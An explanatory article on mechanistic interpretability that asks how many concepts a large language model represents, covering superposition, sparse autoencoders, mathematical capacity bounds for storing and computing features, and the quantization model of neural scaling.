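# How many concepts a large language model holds, and whether they can all be listed

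## What is being counted

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. To predict well, it has to represent a great deal about that text in its internal numbers, for example that the language is French, that a bracket is still open, that the subject is the Golden Gate Bridge, or that the writer is being sarcastic. A concept is anything like this that a person could name or describe and that a model may represent internally. Since 2023, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, have extracted candidate concepts from language models, first thousands and then millions. Nobody knows how many concepts there are, or whether anyone could list them all.

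People want to know the number mostly because a complete list would let them establish which concepts a model lacks. One good example is enough to show that a model represents deception. To show that it represents nothing about, say, making a nerve agent, someone has to search a list and find no entry, which is weak evidence if the list has gaps. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) include verifying that a capability is absent among the tasks that most require looking inside the network, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present.

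### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, short strings that are often whole common words and sometimes fragments of rarer ones. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the list passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two working parts: an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Each computes an adjustment and adds it on, so that after layer l the list h is

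hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The numbers a layer produces for a token are called activations. A token with d activations corresponds to a point in a d-dimensional space, called activation space. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studied Pythia-70M, a small open model whose residual stream has 512 dimensions. Large models have thousands. The best-known counts each come from a single layer, so they leave out whatever a model represents only in other layers.

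A model's concepts can't be reliably counted by the simplest method, noting what each MLP neuron tracks, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that became active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, in a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and in large language models single-purpose neurons seem to be the exception.

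There is no reason to expect any single axis of the residual stream to mean anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explains that an engineer could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it. The model would then compute exactly what it did before, although every number in the activation vector would have changed.

### Features as directions

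Researchers therefore look for directions, which may point anywhere in the space. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that activations are sums of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + zₘ(x)aₘ = Σᵢ zᵢ(x)aᵢ

The text is x and the activations are f(x). Each aᵢ is a direction, each zᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i in that text, and m is the number of features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title" as an example. The features for tennis, each of the two players, a championship match, an event in England and a decisive victory would have strengths above zero, while almost all others, such as those for cats and algebraic geometry, would have a strength of zero. Sparsity, written as k or L0, is the number of features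 active on one token, and the approach depends on this number being small.

Researchers don't yet know how much of a model the formula covers. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all concepts are best represented this way, from a weaker version, that only some are. The weaker version has decent support because researchers can read many concepts off the activations with a simple weighted sum and push a model's output towards a topic by adding a direction to its activations. The strong version has known counterexamples, and the survey treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

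A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, in the simplest account as one direction in activation space. Which properties count is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, any function of the text, would allow endless features, including mixtures such as cat-plus-car. The second allowed only properties that people understand, so it would miss anything a network had learned that people had not. They tentatively chose the third, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and conceded that it was slightly circular.

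Researchers still use the word "feature" in different ways. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and components of circuits among the things they call features. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the confusion to blurring a distinction that philosophers routinely make between a vehicle (the thing inside the system that carries information) and its content (what the information is about). For example, a direction in activation space is a vehicle, and its content might be the Golden Gate Bridge. The distinction matters for counting because one content may have several vehicles. Barez and colleagues use refusal as an example. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but other structures in the model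 may also represent refusal.

### Superposition

In a space of d dimensions, at most d directions can all be perpendicular to one another. In superposition, a model stores more than d features by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

This is easiest to see in a plane, though the angles there are far from ideal. Suppose three arrows of length 1 point from the centre of a clock face to twelve, four and eight. Each arrow stands for one feature and makes an angle of 120 degrees with the other two. Projecting the activations onto a feature's arrow gives a reading of that feature's strength. If only the twelve o'clock feature is present, with strength 1, the reading is 1 on its own arrow and −0.5 on each of the other two, although neither of those features is present. These false readings are called interference, and in this case they do no harm because setting negative readings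 to zero removes them.

If the twelve and four o'clock features are both present with strength 1, their sum is an arrow of length 1 pointing to two o'clock, and each feature reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present at that strength, the arrows cancel, and the activations look the same as if no feature were present. So a plane can hold three features if they seldom occur together. In thousands of dimensions, the arrows can lie much closer to right angles, so each disturbs the others less.

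Small networks do learn arrangements like this. Elhage and colleagues trained one to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two opposite pairs. At 90 percent absence, it stored all five as a pentagon.

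Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Bricken and colleagues describe a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which determines the next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training would favour the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

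### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sparse sums of directions, finding those directions is an old mathematical problem called dictionary learning. The usual tool in this field is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large set. Researchers run the model under study, the subject model, on a large body of text and record its activations at one layer. Bricken and colleagues recorded 8 billion of them. The autoencoder then processes each recorded activation in two stages.

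The encoder measures how far the list x points along each of its stored directions, adds an adjustable offset and turns anything negative into zero. That leaves one number per unit, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each unit's direction by its number and adds up the results, which gives a rebuilt list x̂. In the simple version that Cunningham and colleagues used, both stages share the same directions fᵢ, each of length 1:

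cᵢ = max(0, fᵢ·x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

Training adjusts the directions and offsets to reduce the loss. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, which measures the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. The second term penalises activity, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the autoencoder could spread every token over all its units, and there would be little pressure towards units that a person might recognise. No one specifies the concepts in advance. After training, people or another language model look at the passages on which a unit is active and propose a description.

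*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) calls each of these learned units a latent. Many other papers, including *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), call them features. The word "features" can mislead anyone trying to count, because a latent may not correspond to a feature of the subject model.

To see how the loss is computed, suppose a subject model has two numbers per token and an autoencoder has four latents with these directions: bridges (1, 0), French (0, 1), cookery (−1, 0) and law (0, −1). For a token with activations (3, 0.5), and with all offsets at zero, the encoder computes 3, 0.5, −3 and −0.5. It then sets the negative values to zero, which leaves bridges at 3 and French at 0.5. The decoder computes 3 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (3, 0.5). This matches the original activations exactly, so the error is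 0. The penalty is α × (3 + 0.5) = 3.5α.

With every offset now set to −0.5, the encoder computes 2.5, 0, −3.5 and −1, so only bridges stays active, at 2.5. The copy is (2.5, 0), the squared error is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and the penalty is 2.5α. At α = 0.1, the loss is 0.35 with zero offsets and 0.75 with the negative ones, so the faint trace of French stays. At α = 1, the losses are 3.5 and 3, so the negative offsets give the lower loss and French drops out. The model's activations are the same in both cases, so the researcher's choice of α decides whether French is on the list for this token.

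The negative offsets also give bridges a value of 2.5 when its strength is 3, a distortion called shrinkage. Gao and colleagues avoid it by dropping the sparsity penalty and keeping only the k largest latents, with k chosen in advance. With zero offsets and k = 1, the copy in the example is (3, 0) and its squared error is 0.25.

### Three different numbers

"How many concepts does the model hold?" can be a question about capacity, meaning how many features could fit. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) ask how many features one layer of d neurons can store if at most k features are active at once and readings may be off by a small amount. This can be worked out mathematically without examining any model, so the answer does not show what a particular model has learned.

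The question can also be about the dictionary a researcher trained. The dictionary size is the number of latents, which the researcher sets before training starts. In the compass example it was four. A latent is dead if it never becomes active over a large sample of text, usually ten million tokens, and alive otherwise. If the sample held no legal text and nothing else activated the law latent, that latent would be dead and the dictionary would have three alive latents. In the largest dictionaries of 2024, about 12 million of 34 million latents were alive for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and 93 percent of 16 million were alive for OpenAI's GPT-4.

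Even whether a latent counts as "alive" depends on the test. Barez and colleagues give an activation rate below 0.01 percent as an example of a threshold for a dead latent. A latent that is active on one token in 20,000 would fail that test, but it would pass the usual one because it would activate about 500 times in ten million tokens. Counts of alive latents from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

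Most people who ask the question want to know how many distinct concepts the model uses. The number of alive latents may not be close to that. Suppose the subject model in the compass example had only two features, temperature running from west (cold) to east (hot) and formality running from south to north. Latents cannot go below zero, so the autoencoder would need one latent for hot, another for cold, and two more for formality, making four alive latents for two features. The count can just as easily be too low, because an autoencoder with too few latents has to leave something out.

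Barez and colleagues adopt a definition under which a model "uses" a concept only if a feature's activity both predicts the concept's presence and affects the model's behaviour. Peng and colleagues think there is a definite set of features to find, but say that its size is unknown and likely very large. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct decomposition, and Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are fundamentally made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

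### Features that are not concepts

Anthropic promoted its Claude 3 Sonnet work as having identified how millions of concepts are represented in the model, but it had counted latents. The philosopher Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that many latents seem to correspond to concepts, such as Rwanda or the Golden Gate Bridge, but he does not equate the two. His main example is a latent for sycophancy, which is active when the model flatters. A person can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, and the same may be true of a model, in which case the latent would track a trait of the system. Other latents may stand for whole propositions, such as that a piece of code is unsafe, or for attitudes such as uncertainty.

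A list of active concepts also may not show which proposition a model is representing. Chalmers points out that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". He thinks there cannot be a separate latent for every proposition, so models must combine concepts somehow. A complete list of concepts would then be something like a dictionary, which contains a language's words but not the sentences they can form.

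Barez and colleagues use a broader notion of a concept, which includes any distinct, reusable unit of information, even one that people have no words for. These unnamed units would still be features of the model, but a census that relies on human descriptions would tend to miss them.

### Rare concepts

Any census also has to deal with how unevenly things occur in text. Words follow Zipf's law fairly well, which means that the nth most common word occurs roughly 1/n as often as the most common one. The hundredth, for example, occurs about a hundredth as often as the first. If concepts do the same, a few are very common, followed by a tail of rarer ones that thins out slowly and has no obvious end. Templeton and colleagues found a systematic relationship between how often a concept occurs and how large a dictionary must be to contain a latent for it.

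For a rough sense of scale, suppose the most common concept is present on one token in ten. The concept at rank one million would then appear on one token in ten million, or about once in the sample usually used to tell alive latents from dead ones. The concept at rank ten million would appear on one token in a hundred million. If its appearances fell at random, a latent that tracked it perfectly would still look dead in about nine samples out of ten.

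## Mathematical limits: how many concepts fit in one layer

A layer with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. The number of features that could fit therefore depends on how much interference is tolerable and how many features are active at once.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

A layer with d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular arrows, because each one takes up a dimension. Any further arrow is a combination of those d and overlaps with at least one of them. For two arrows of length 1, the overlap is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 at right angles and 1 if the arrows coincide. This overlap also equals the false reading that one feature, present at strength 1, produces on the other's arrow.

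There is a hard limit on how small the overlaps can be. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, state it as the Welch–Rankin bound: among n arrows in d dimensions, the largest overlap, ignoring its sign, is at least

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

For the three arrows on the clock face, n is 3 and d is 2, so the limit is 0.5 and no other arrangement of three arrows does better. For a million arrows in 10,000 dimensions, the limit is just under 0.01, which corresponds to an angle of 89.4 degrees.

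Random arrows come fairly close to this. Suppose a coin toss sets each of an arrow's d coordinates to +1/√d or −1/√d. The overlap of two such arrows is the number of coordinates on which they agree minus the number on which they disagree, all divided by d. With 10,000 coordinates, two arrows agree on 5,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so a typical overlap is about 0.01 in either direction. An overlap of 0.1 would require 5,500 agreements, ten standard deviations above the average.

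Garg and colleagues use this construction in one of their proofs. The chance that a given pair overlaps by more than μ is at most 2exp(−dμ²/2), which for μ = 0.1 and d = 10,000 is about 4 in 10²². Since m arrows form about m²/2 pairs, the expected number of offending pairs is at most m²exp(−dμ²/2). As long as that is below 1, some sequence of coin tosses must produce no offending pair at all. Setting it equal to 1 gives

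ln m = dμ²/4

For μ = 0.1 and d = 10,000, ln m is 25, so about 7 × 10¹⁰ vectors fit, with every pair within six degrees of a right angle. This number grows exponentially with d, so doubling d squares it.

### Storing a feature and reading it back

A stored feature is useful only if something can read it. Garg and colleagues separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activations are a sum of feature arrows, each scaled by its feature's strength. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe, a list of d weights, such that the weighted sum of the activations is within a small error ε of the feature's true strength. Elhage and colleagues had assumed that linear representation implies linear accessibility, because a neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum.

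One of the two claims can be true without the other when a more sophisticated decoder is available. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example in which the three clock-face arrows stand for red, green and blue. A dark red, with only red active at 1/3, lands on the same point as a salmon with red at 1 and green and blue at 2/3 each. Projecting that point onto the three arrows gives the right value for the dark red's red component but wrongly gives −1/6 for both green and blue. A decoder that selects the combination with the smallest total strength would choose the dark red, with a total of 1/3, over the salmon, with a total of 7/3, and recover the dark red exactly.

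This is the idea behind compressed sensing, a field of signal processing that took shape in the mid-2000s. Its classical result is that a layer can store m features, with at most k active at once, and a decoder of this kind can recover them exactly if

d = O(k log(m/k))

The O means "at most a constant multiple of". However, the decoder has to search among all the combinations of features that could have produced the activations, and a single neuron can't do that.

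A decoder limited to linear probes needs more neurons. Garg and colleagues prove that d = O(k² log m) neurons are enough and that d must be at least of the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k), where m is the number of features and k is the number active at once. For a fixed k, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Doubling k, however, roughly quadruples the number of neurons that linear probes need, compared with roughly doubling it for a decoder without this limit.

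The first of these two bounds follows from the coin-tossed arrows. If each feature's arrow also serves as its probe, and every overlap between arrows is below ε/k, then k active features disturb a reading by less than k × ε/k = ε. Putting μ = ε/k into the formula above gives d = 4k² ln m/ε².

The other bound is harder to prove because the proof has to rule out every possible arrangement. It uses a table with m rows and m columns, where the entry in row i and column j is the reading on probe i when only feature j is present. Good probes need entries near 1 on the diagonal and near 0 everywhere else. All the information passes through d numbers, so the table has at most d independent rows. Noga Alon proved in 2003 that a table with 1s on the diagonal and tiny entries elsewhere must have many independent rows. If d is too small, every group of m/(4k + 1) features therefore contains a pair in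 which one feature disturbs the other's probe by more than ε/k.

The features can be drawn as dots, with a line joining every disturbing pair. Turán's theorem, a classical result about such drawings, implies that there are enough lines for at least 2k features to disturb some single probe. At least k of them push its reading in the same direction. If those k features are on and the probe's own feature is off, the reading is more than ε away from the correct value of 0.

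A neuron also adds an offset and applies a cutoff, so it isn't purely linear. Garg and colleagues show that the same lower bound holds for on-or-off features when each probe has its own offset and an increasing activation function.

Features can be read accurately even when their arrows are far from perpendicular. Suppose a layer stores *cat* along (1, 0) and *happy* along (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The probe (1, −1) reads *cat* exactly and gives 0 for *happy*, while the probe (0, 1) reads *happy* exactly and gives 0 for *cat*. Each probe only needs to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' arrows. Garg and colleagues construct large sets in which all the arrows point in nearly the same direction and the readings are still accurate, although this becomes impossible if every arrow and probe must have length 1 and the error must be tiny. Strong overlap between two latents'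 decoder directions therefore doesn't show that a model confuses the corresponding features.

### A worked example with 10,000 dimensions

This illustrative calculation assumes a layer with d = 10,000, randomly chosen directions, features that are either absent (strength 0) or present (strength 1), and a cutoff of 0.5. A reading is then correct as long as interference stays below 0.5.

If the readings must be correct for every possible set of k active features, each overlap must stay below 0.5/k, because in the worst case all the overlaps add up. ln m is then about d(0.5/k)²/4. At k = 5 the permitted overlap is 0.1, and about 7 × 10¹⁰ features fit. At k = 10 it is 0.05, ln m is 6.25, and only about 500 features fit. This guarantee is therefore no use at k = 10, since perpendicular directions would hold 10,000 features with no interference.

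For most inputs, though, positive and negative overlaps will partly cancel. The sum of k overlaps with random signs has a typical size of √(k/d), which is 0.1 when k = 100 and d = 10,000. An error of 0.5 is then five standard deviations out, and the chance that any one absent feature has an error that large is at most exp(−0.25d/(2k)) = exp(−12.5), or about 1 in 270,000. On this estimate, a layer could hold about 270,000 features before false alarms averaged one per token. In general, the number of features m that a layer could hold at that error rate is given by ln m ≈ 0.25d/(2k).

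| Features active at once (k) | Features that fit, worst case | Features that fit, random-signed interference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁰⁸ |
| 10 | 500 | 2 × 10⁵⁴ |
| 50 | 1 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 100 | 1 | 270,000 |
| 200 | 1 | 500 |

The number of features a layer can hold depends on how many are active at once (k) and on whether the error limit applies to the worst input or to a typical one. At k = 10, the layer can hold 500 features under the worst-input limit, but more than there are atoms in the Earth under the typical-input limit. Under the typical-input limit (last column), doubling k from 100 to 200 cuts capacity from 270,000 features to fewer than the layer could hold using perpendicular directions. The value of k for real models is uncertain because the number of latents active per token in a sparse autoencoder depends partly on the researcher's settings.

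Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove a more exact result in *The Ball and the Box*. With random directions, random on-off inputs and a cutoff of 0.5, the required width approaches d = 8k ln m as k and m grow. At least one reading is almost certain to be wrong if the width is somewhat below this value, and all readings are almost certain to be right if it is somewhat above. For d = 10,000 and k = 100, the formula gives m ≈ 270,000, which matches the typical-case figure.

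The choice of cutoff matters surprisingly much. Absent features vastly outnumber present ones, so most of the errors at a cutoff of 0.5 are false alarms, and a higher cutoff removes many of these at the cost of a greater risk of missing features that are present. With the best cutoff, the formula that Li and colleagues derive becomes

d = k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln m))²

At k = 100 this allows about 3 × 10¹⁰ features with a cutoff near 0.7, more than 100,000 times as many as before, with no change to the directions or the number of neurons. The formula is only approximate for k as small as 100, but a jump this large is a good reason not to quote any single figure as the capacity of a layer. The search-based decoder from compressed sensing would allow even more, about 5 × 10²³ features, since it needs about 2k ln(m/k) measurements in the typical case.

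In the worst case, an arrangement called an equiangular tight frame can tolerate more active features than random directions can. Every pair of arrows in the frame has the same overlap, ignoring sign, and this overlap is as small as the Welch–Rankin bound allows. Ivanitskiy and colleagues derive the exact number of active features such a frame can tolerate. With 10,000 dimensions and many more arrows, it would be 50, compared with fewer than 10 for the random construction. These frames exist only for certain combinations of the number of dimensions and the number of arrows, so a network could not always use one.

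### Whether real layers resemble the random model

In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) tested the assumption that directions are random on 40 published matrices. Of these, 24 were sparse autoencoder decoders and 16 were MLP weight matrices from a single model. For each matrix, they calculated the average squared interference under the best possible linear readout and compared it with the theoretical minimum for a matrix of that shape.

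Random matrices came within 0.05 percent of the minimum, while all 40 published matrices were 0.55 to 20 percent above it. Borobia and colleagues also trained autoencoders on an untrained, randomly initialised copy of one model. The decoders of these autoencoders were 0.38 to 0.65 percent above the minimum in all ten layers compared, so most of the excess seems to come from what a model has learned rather than from the way autoencoders train.

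The number of features depends exponentially on this excess. In the example with k = 100 and a cutoff of 0.5, an excess of 20 percent that applied evenly to every feature would reduce the number from 270,000 to about 33,000. However, the measurements are of latents and weights, and the model's own feature directions could be arranged differently.

The random model also assumes that features switch on independently. In real text, a headline about Djokovic activates the features for tennis, a championship and probably Wimbledon together. If the arrows of such features overlap with the same sign, their interference adds up much as in the worst case. But the layer may do better than a random one if training pushes these arrows apart, because overlaps between features that never occur together do less harm.

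Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure the interference between two latents by multiplying their overlap by how often both are active on the same input and by the average product of their strengths when they are. Two latents that point in similar directions therefore have zero interference if they are never active together. In sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, Costa and Tolooshams found that designs with tight restrictions on their weights selectively reduced the overlap among latents that were active together. Designs with more freedom kept some of that overlap, which could help rebuild the activations. Counting how many directions fit within a fixed overlap would not capture this difference.

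### Computing with features

The limits so far apply only to storing features in a layer and reading them out. A model also has to compute new features from old ones, and the limits on that are much stricter.

Theorists usually study the simplest case, in which a new feature is present exactly when two existing features are both present. For example, a feature for tennis in England could be the AND of *tennis* and *England*. A single neuron can compute this by adding the two inputs, subtracting 1 and setting any negative result to zero. But computing the AND of every pair this way takes one neuron per pair, or 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

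Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, found a method that needs far fewer neurons. Each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features and becomes active when at least two of them are present. The average over all the neurons that take input from both *tennis* and *England* shows whether both are present. Other features will sometimes activate a few of those neurons, but if few features are active at once, the average stays close to the right answer. With m input features already in superposition, the method needs only about √m neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, to make all the pairwise ANDs readable.

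Errors then become a problem in deeper networks, because each layer works from the slightly wrong output of the one before. Hänni and colleagues therefore put an error-correcting layer after each computing layer. A network of width d built this way can compute with about d^1.5 features per layer, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 10,000 that is on the order of a million, though this is only what one construction achieves.

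*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) derives an upper limit by counting the different functions a network might have to compute. If one architecture can compute any list of ANDs depending on its parameters, then different lists need different parameter settings, and the parameters must contain enough bits to tell the lists apart. For m′ output features, this takes at least on the order of m′ log m′ bits.

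A million input features form about 5 × 10¹¹ possible pairs, so specifying one AND of two features takes about 39 bits, and specifying a list of 10 million ANDs takes about 390 million bits. At 16 bits per parameter, that is about 24 million parameters, or one square weight matrix about 4,900 neurons wide. No arrangement of directions can get below this figure, because the argument doesn't depend on how the network works inside.

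The bound implies that a network built from a fixed number of square weight matrices, with a fixed number of bits per parameter, needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons to compute m′ features. With n neurons per layer, such a network can therefore compute at most O(n²/log n) features. For n = 10,000, n²/log n is about ten million, but the theorem does not specify the constant factor. Adler and Shavit also give a construction close to the limit that uses on the order of √m′ · log m′ neurons.

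The limit still holds for a network that gives the wrong output on a fixed share of inputs, provided that share is below one half. It is weaker if the outputs may appear in any order. The construction that nearly matches the limit works well only when very few features are active, because the network it requires grows exponentially with the number of active features. Both results concern on-off features, but many features of a language model vary in strength.

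Li and colleagues also study pairwise ANDs. When m is extremely large compared with k, a layer needs only about 8k ln m neurons for all the ANDs to be readable with a cutoff midway between one and two active inputs, the same number as for reading the original features. This is compatible with the limit above because Li and colleagues count only the neurons holding the inputs and give every AND its own output unit, while Adler and Shavit count the parameters those output units would need.

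Li and colleagues also found that the idea of a typical error is ambiguous. For pairwise ANDs, requiring the average number of errors to vanish can take about twice as many neurons as requiring all outputs to be correct with near certainty. In one simulation with an enormous number of features, all 4,096 random trials were free of errors, yet the calculated average was about 3 × 10¹⁹ errors per trial. Rare events dominate the average because a single unusually large reading can cause errors in a vast number of ANDs at once.

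### Capacity is not use

Most of these theorems prove that a suitable arrangement of directions exists, but not that training would find it. They also take the number of active features as given and assume that concepts are represented linearly, so they aren't evidence that a real model stores its concepts that way.

The storage figures are too large to rule out much. Garg and colleagues point out that if the next layer has d₂ neurons, it contains only d₂ linear probes. If a layer of 10,000 numbers held 7 × 10¹⁰ readable features and fed a layer of 40,000 neurons, the second layer could take only 40,000 weighted sums, so almost no feature could have its own neuron. The limit on computation is more informative because it depends on the number of parameters, but it is still only a maximum. A model with enough parameters to compute ten million features could have learned far fewer.

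A linear probe can read a feature from a layer even if the model never learned that feature. Hänni and colleagues prove that a probe can read the AND of any two inputs to a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights, as long as few inputs are active. They suggest that this could explain why other researchers could read seemingly arbitrary logical combinations of concepts from language models. They also warn that, for the same reason, some features found by sparse autoencoders may play no part in the model's later computation.

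## Theory and controlled training: growth with parameters and data

Theorists have tried to work out how much more a model learns as its size and training data grow. They start from scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls predictably as developers add parameters and data. Other researchers have trained small models on artificial data containing a known amount of information and measured how much of it the models stored.

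### The quantization model

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, averaged over a large sample of text. The loss falls roughly as a power of the number of parameters N, so each tenfold increase in N cuts it by about the same percentage. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain this by supposing that models learn in discrete units. They call each unit a quantum, an indivisible module that, for instance, retrieves a fact or implements an algorithm.

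Growth in the number of quanta is only a rough guide to growth in the number of features, because quanta and features don't correspond one to one. One quantum that Michaud and colleagues report, the skill of continuing a numerical sequence, could draw on several features, and a feature such as French could serve many quanta.

The derivation assumes that a model has either learned a quantum or not, that it learns the most often used quanta first, and that their frequencies follow a power law. The nth quantum then helps to predict a share pₙ of all tokens:

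pₙ = n^−(1+a) / ζ(1+a)

The constant ζ(1+a) makes the shares add up to 1. In the plain form of Zipf's law, a = 0, so a measures how much faster the frequencies fall than they would under that law.

Suppose also that each token depends on only one quantum, and that learning a quantum lowers the loss on its tokens by a fixed amount Δ. A model that has learned the first n quanta still pays Δ on every token that depends on a later one. Its loss L therefore exceeds the lowest possible loss L∞ by

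L − L∞ = Δ(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …) ≈ Δn^−a / (aζ(1+a))

The last step replaces the sum with an integral. To bring in model size, Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C. A model with N parameters then learns N/C quanta, and its excess loss falls as N^−a.

For data, they assume that a model needs τ examples of a quantum before it learns it. A training set of D tokens contains about Dpₙ examples of quantum n, so the last quantum learned is the one for which Dpₙ = τ. Solving for n gives

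n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(1+a))

At a = 0.1, ten times the parameters give ten times the quanta, but ten times the data give only 10^(1/1.1), or about 8 times, because each further quantum is rarer than the one before. A model with ten times the parameters would need about 12.6 times the data to learn ten times the quanta. With less, the data would limit how many it learned.

The loss falls slowly as the number of quanta grows. At a = 0.1, ten times as many quanta reduce the excess loss by 21 percent, and halving it takes 1,024 times as many. If the theory is right, a model could therefore learn far more while its loss improves only modestly.

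The theory gives a rate of growth but not a total, because nobody has measured C or τ for a language model. Suppose a = 0.1 and the training set has 300 billion tokens, about the size that the research group EleutherAI used for its Pythia models. The formula then gives about 6 million quanta if each one needs 1,000 examples, and about 390 million if each needs 10.

### Tests of the quantization model

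Michaud and colleagues first tested the derivation on a task they built to satisfy its assumptions. In each of the task's 500 subtasks, a network had to determine whether the number of 1s among three particular bits of a 100-bit string was odd or even. A marker in the input showed which subtask applied, and the subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with a = 0.4. The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons.

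Each subtask went from unsolved to solved quite suddenly as the networks or the training sets grew, while the average loss fell smoothly. The number of subtasks learned grew approximately as D^(1/(1+a)), as the derivation predicts. Other predictions were less accurate. The exponent for training steps was about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29, because the networks learned rare subtasks sooner than expected. The exponent for parameters, which should equal a, was lower than a when a was small and higher when a was large, so the assumption that each quantum takes a fixed number of parameters is only an approximation even here.

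This is decent evidence that the arithmetic works when the data come in discrete units with power-law frequencies. The evidence that language has this structure is weaker.

Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters on about ten million tokens. Over the six smallest models, loss fell as a power of parameter count with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model did not fit the trend. Estimating a = 0.083 from this curve applies the theory but doesn't test it. Single tokens provide a better test, because a token that depends on one quantum should become easy to predict at one model size. Some tokens did, but for most, loss fell at several sizes.

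That pattern could mean that most tokens depend on many quanta, each learned at a different size, or that learning is gradual and there are no discrete units. Michaud and colleagues say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption and concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation.

They also tried to measure the frequencies of quanta directly. For each of 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently, they computed the gradient, which lists how much the loss on that token would respond to a small change in each parameter. Tokens that rely on the same mechanism should have similar gradients, so they grouped the tokens by gradient. Many of the groups made sense to a human reader. When they ranked the groups by size, the sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, compared with the −1.083 that the loss curve implies.

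Michaud and colleagues consider this within the margin of error, which they put at 0.2 or more. On the artificial task, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. Any slope between −1.04 and −1.44 would fit the measurement, so ten times the data could yield between 5 and 9 times as many quanta.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the discrete units but questions when they are learned. It reports that the quantization model predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. Its alternative, the Domino model, gives both exponents the same value, which would make the number of skills grow in proportion to training steps. Adding parameters does reduce the loss as a power law, but both models predict that it won't if skill frequencies follow Zipf's law in its plain form.

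### Scaling laws without new units

The loss could also fall with size even if the model learns nothing more. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose that a wider model stores the same features with less interference. They adapted the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, and in some experiments gave it 10,240 features to compress into m dimensions. They controlled how much superposition the network used by adjusting weight decay, a training setting that shrinks a network's weights or, when negative, keeps them from shrinking.

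With weak superposition, the network represented the most frequent features and ignored the rest. Its loss came from the missing features, as in the quantization model, and fell as a power of width only if the feature frequencies followed a power law. With strong superposition, the network represented essentially all the features at every width, and its loss came from overlaps between their directions. The typical squared overlap in a network of width m is about 1/m, so the loss fell as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions, even though wider networks represented essentially the same features.

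Liu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and used its row in the model's output matrix as the feature's direction. The mean squared overlap between these rows fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on size fell as m^(−0.91 ± 0.04), close to the predicted 1/m.

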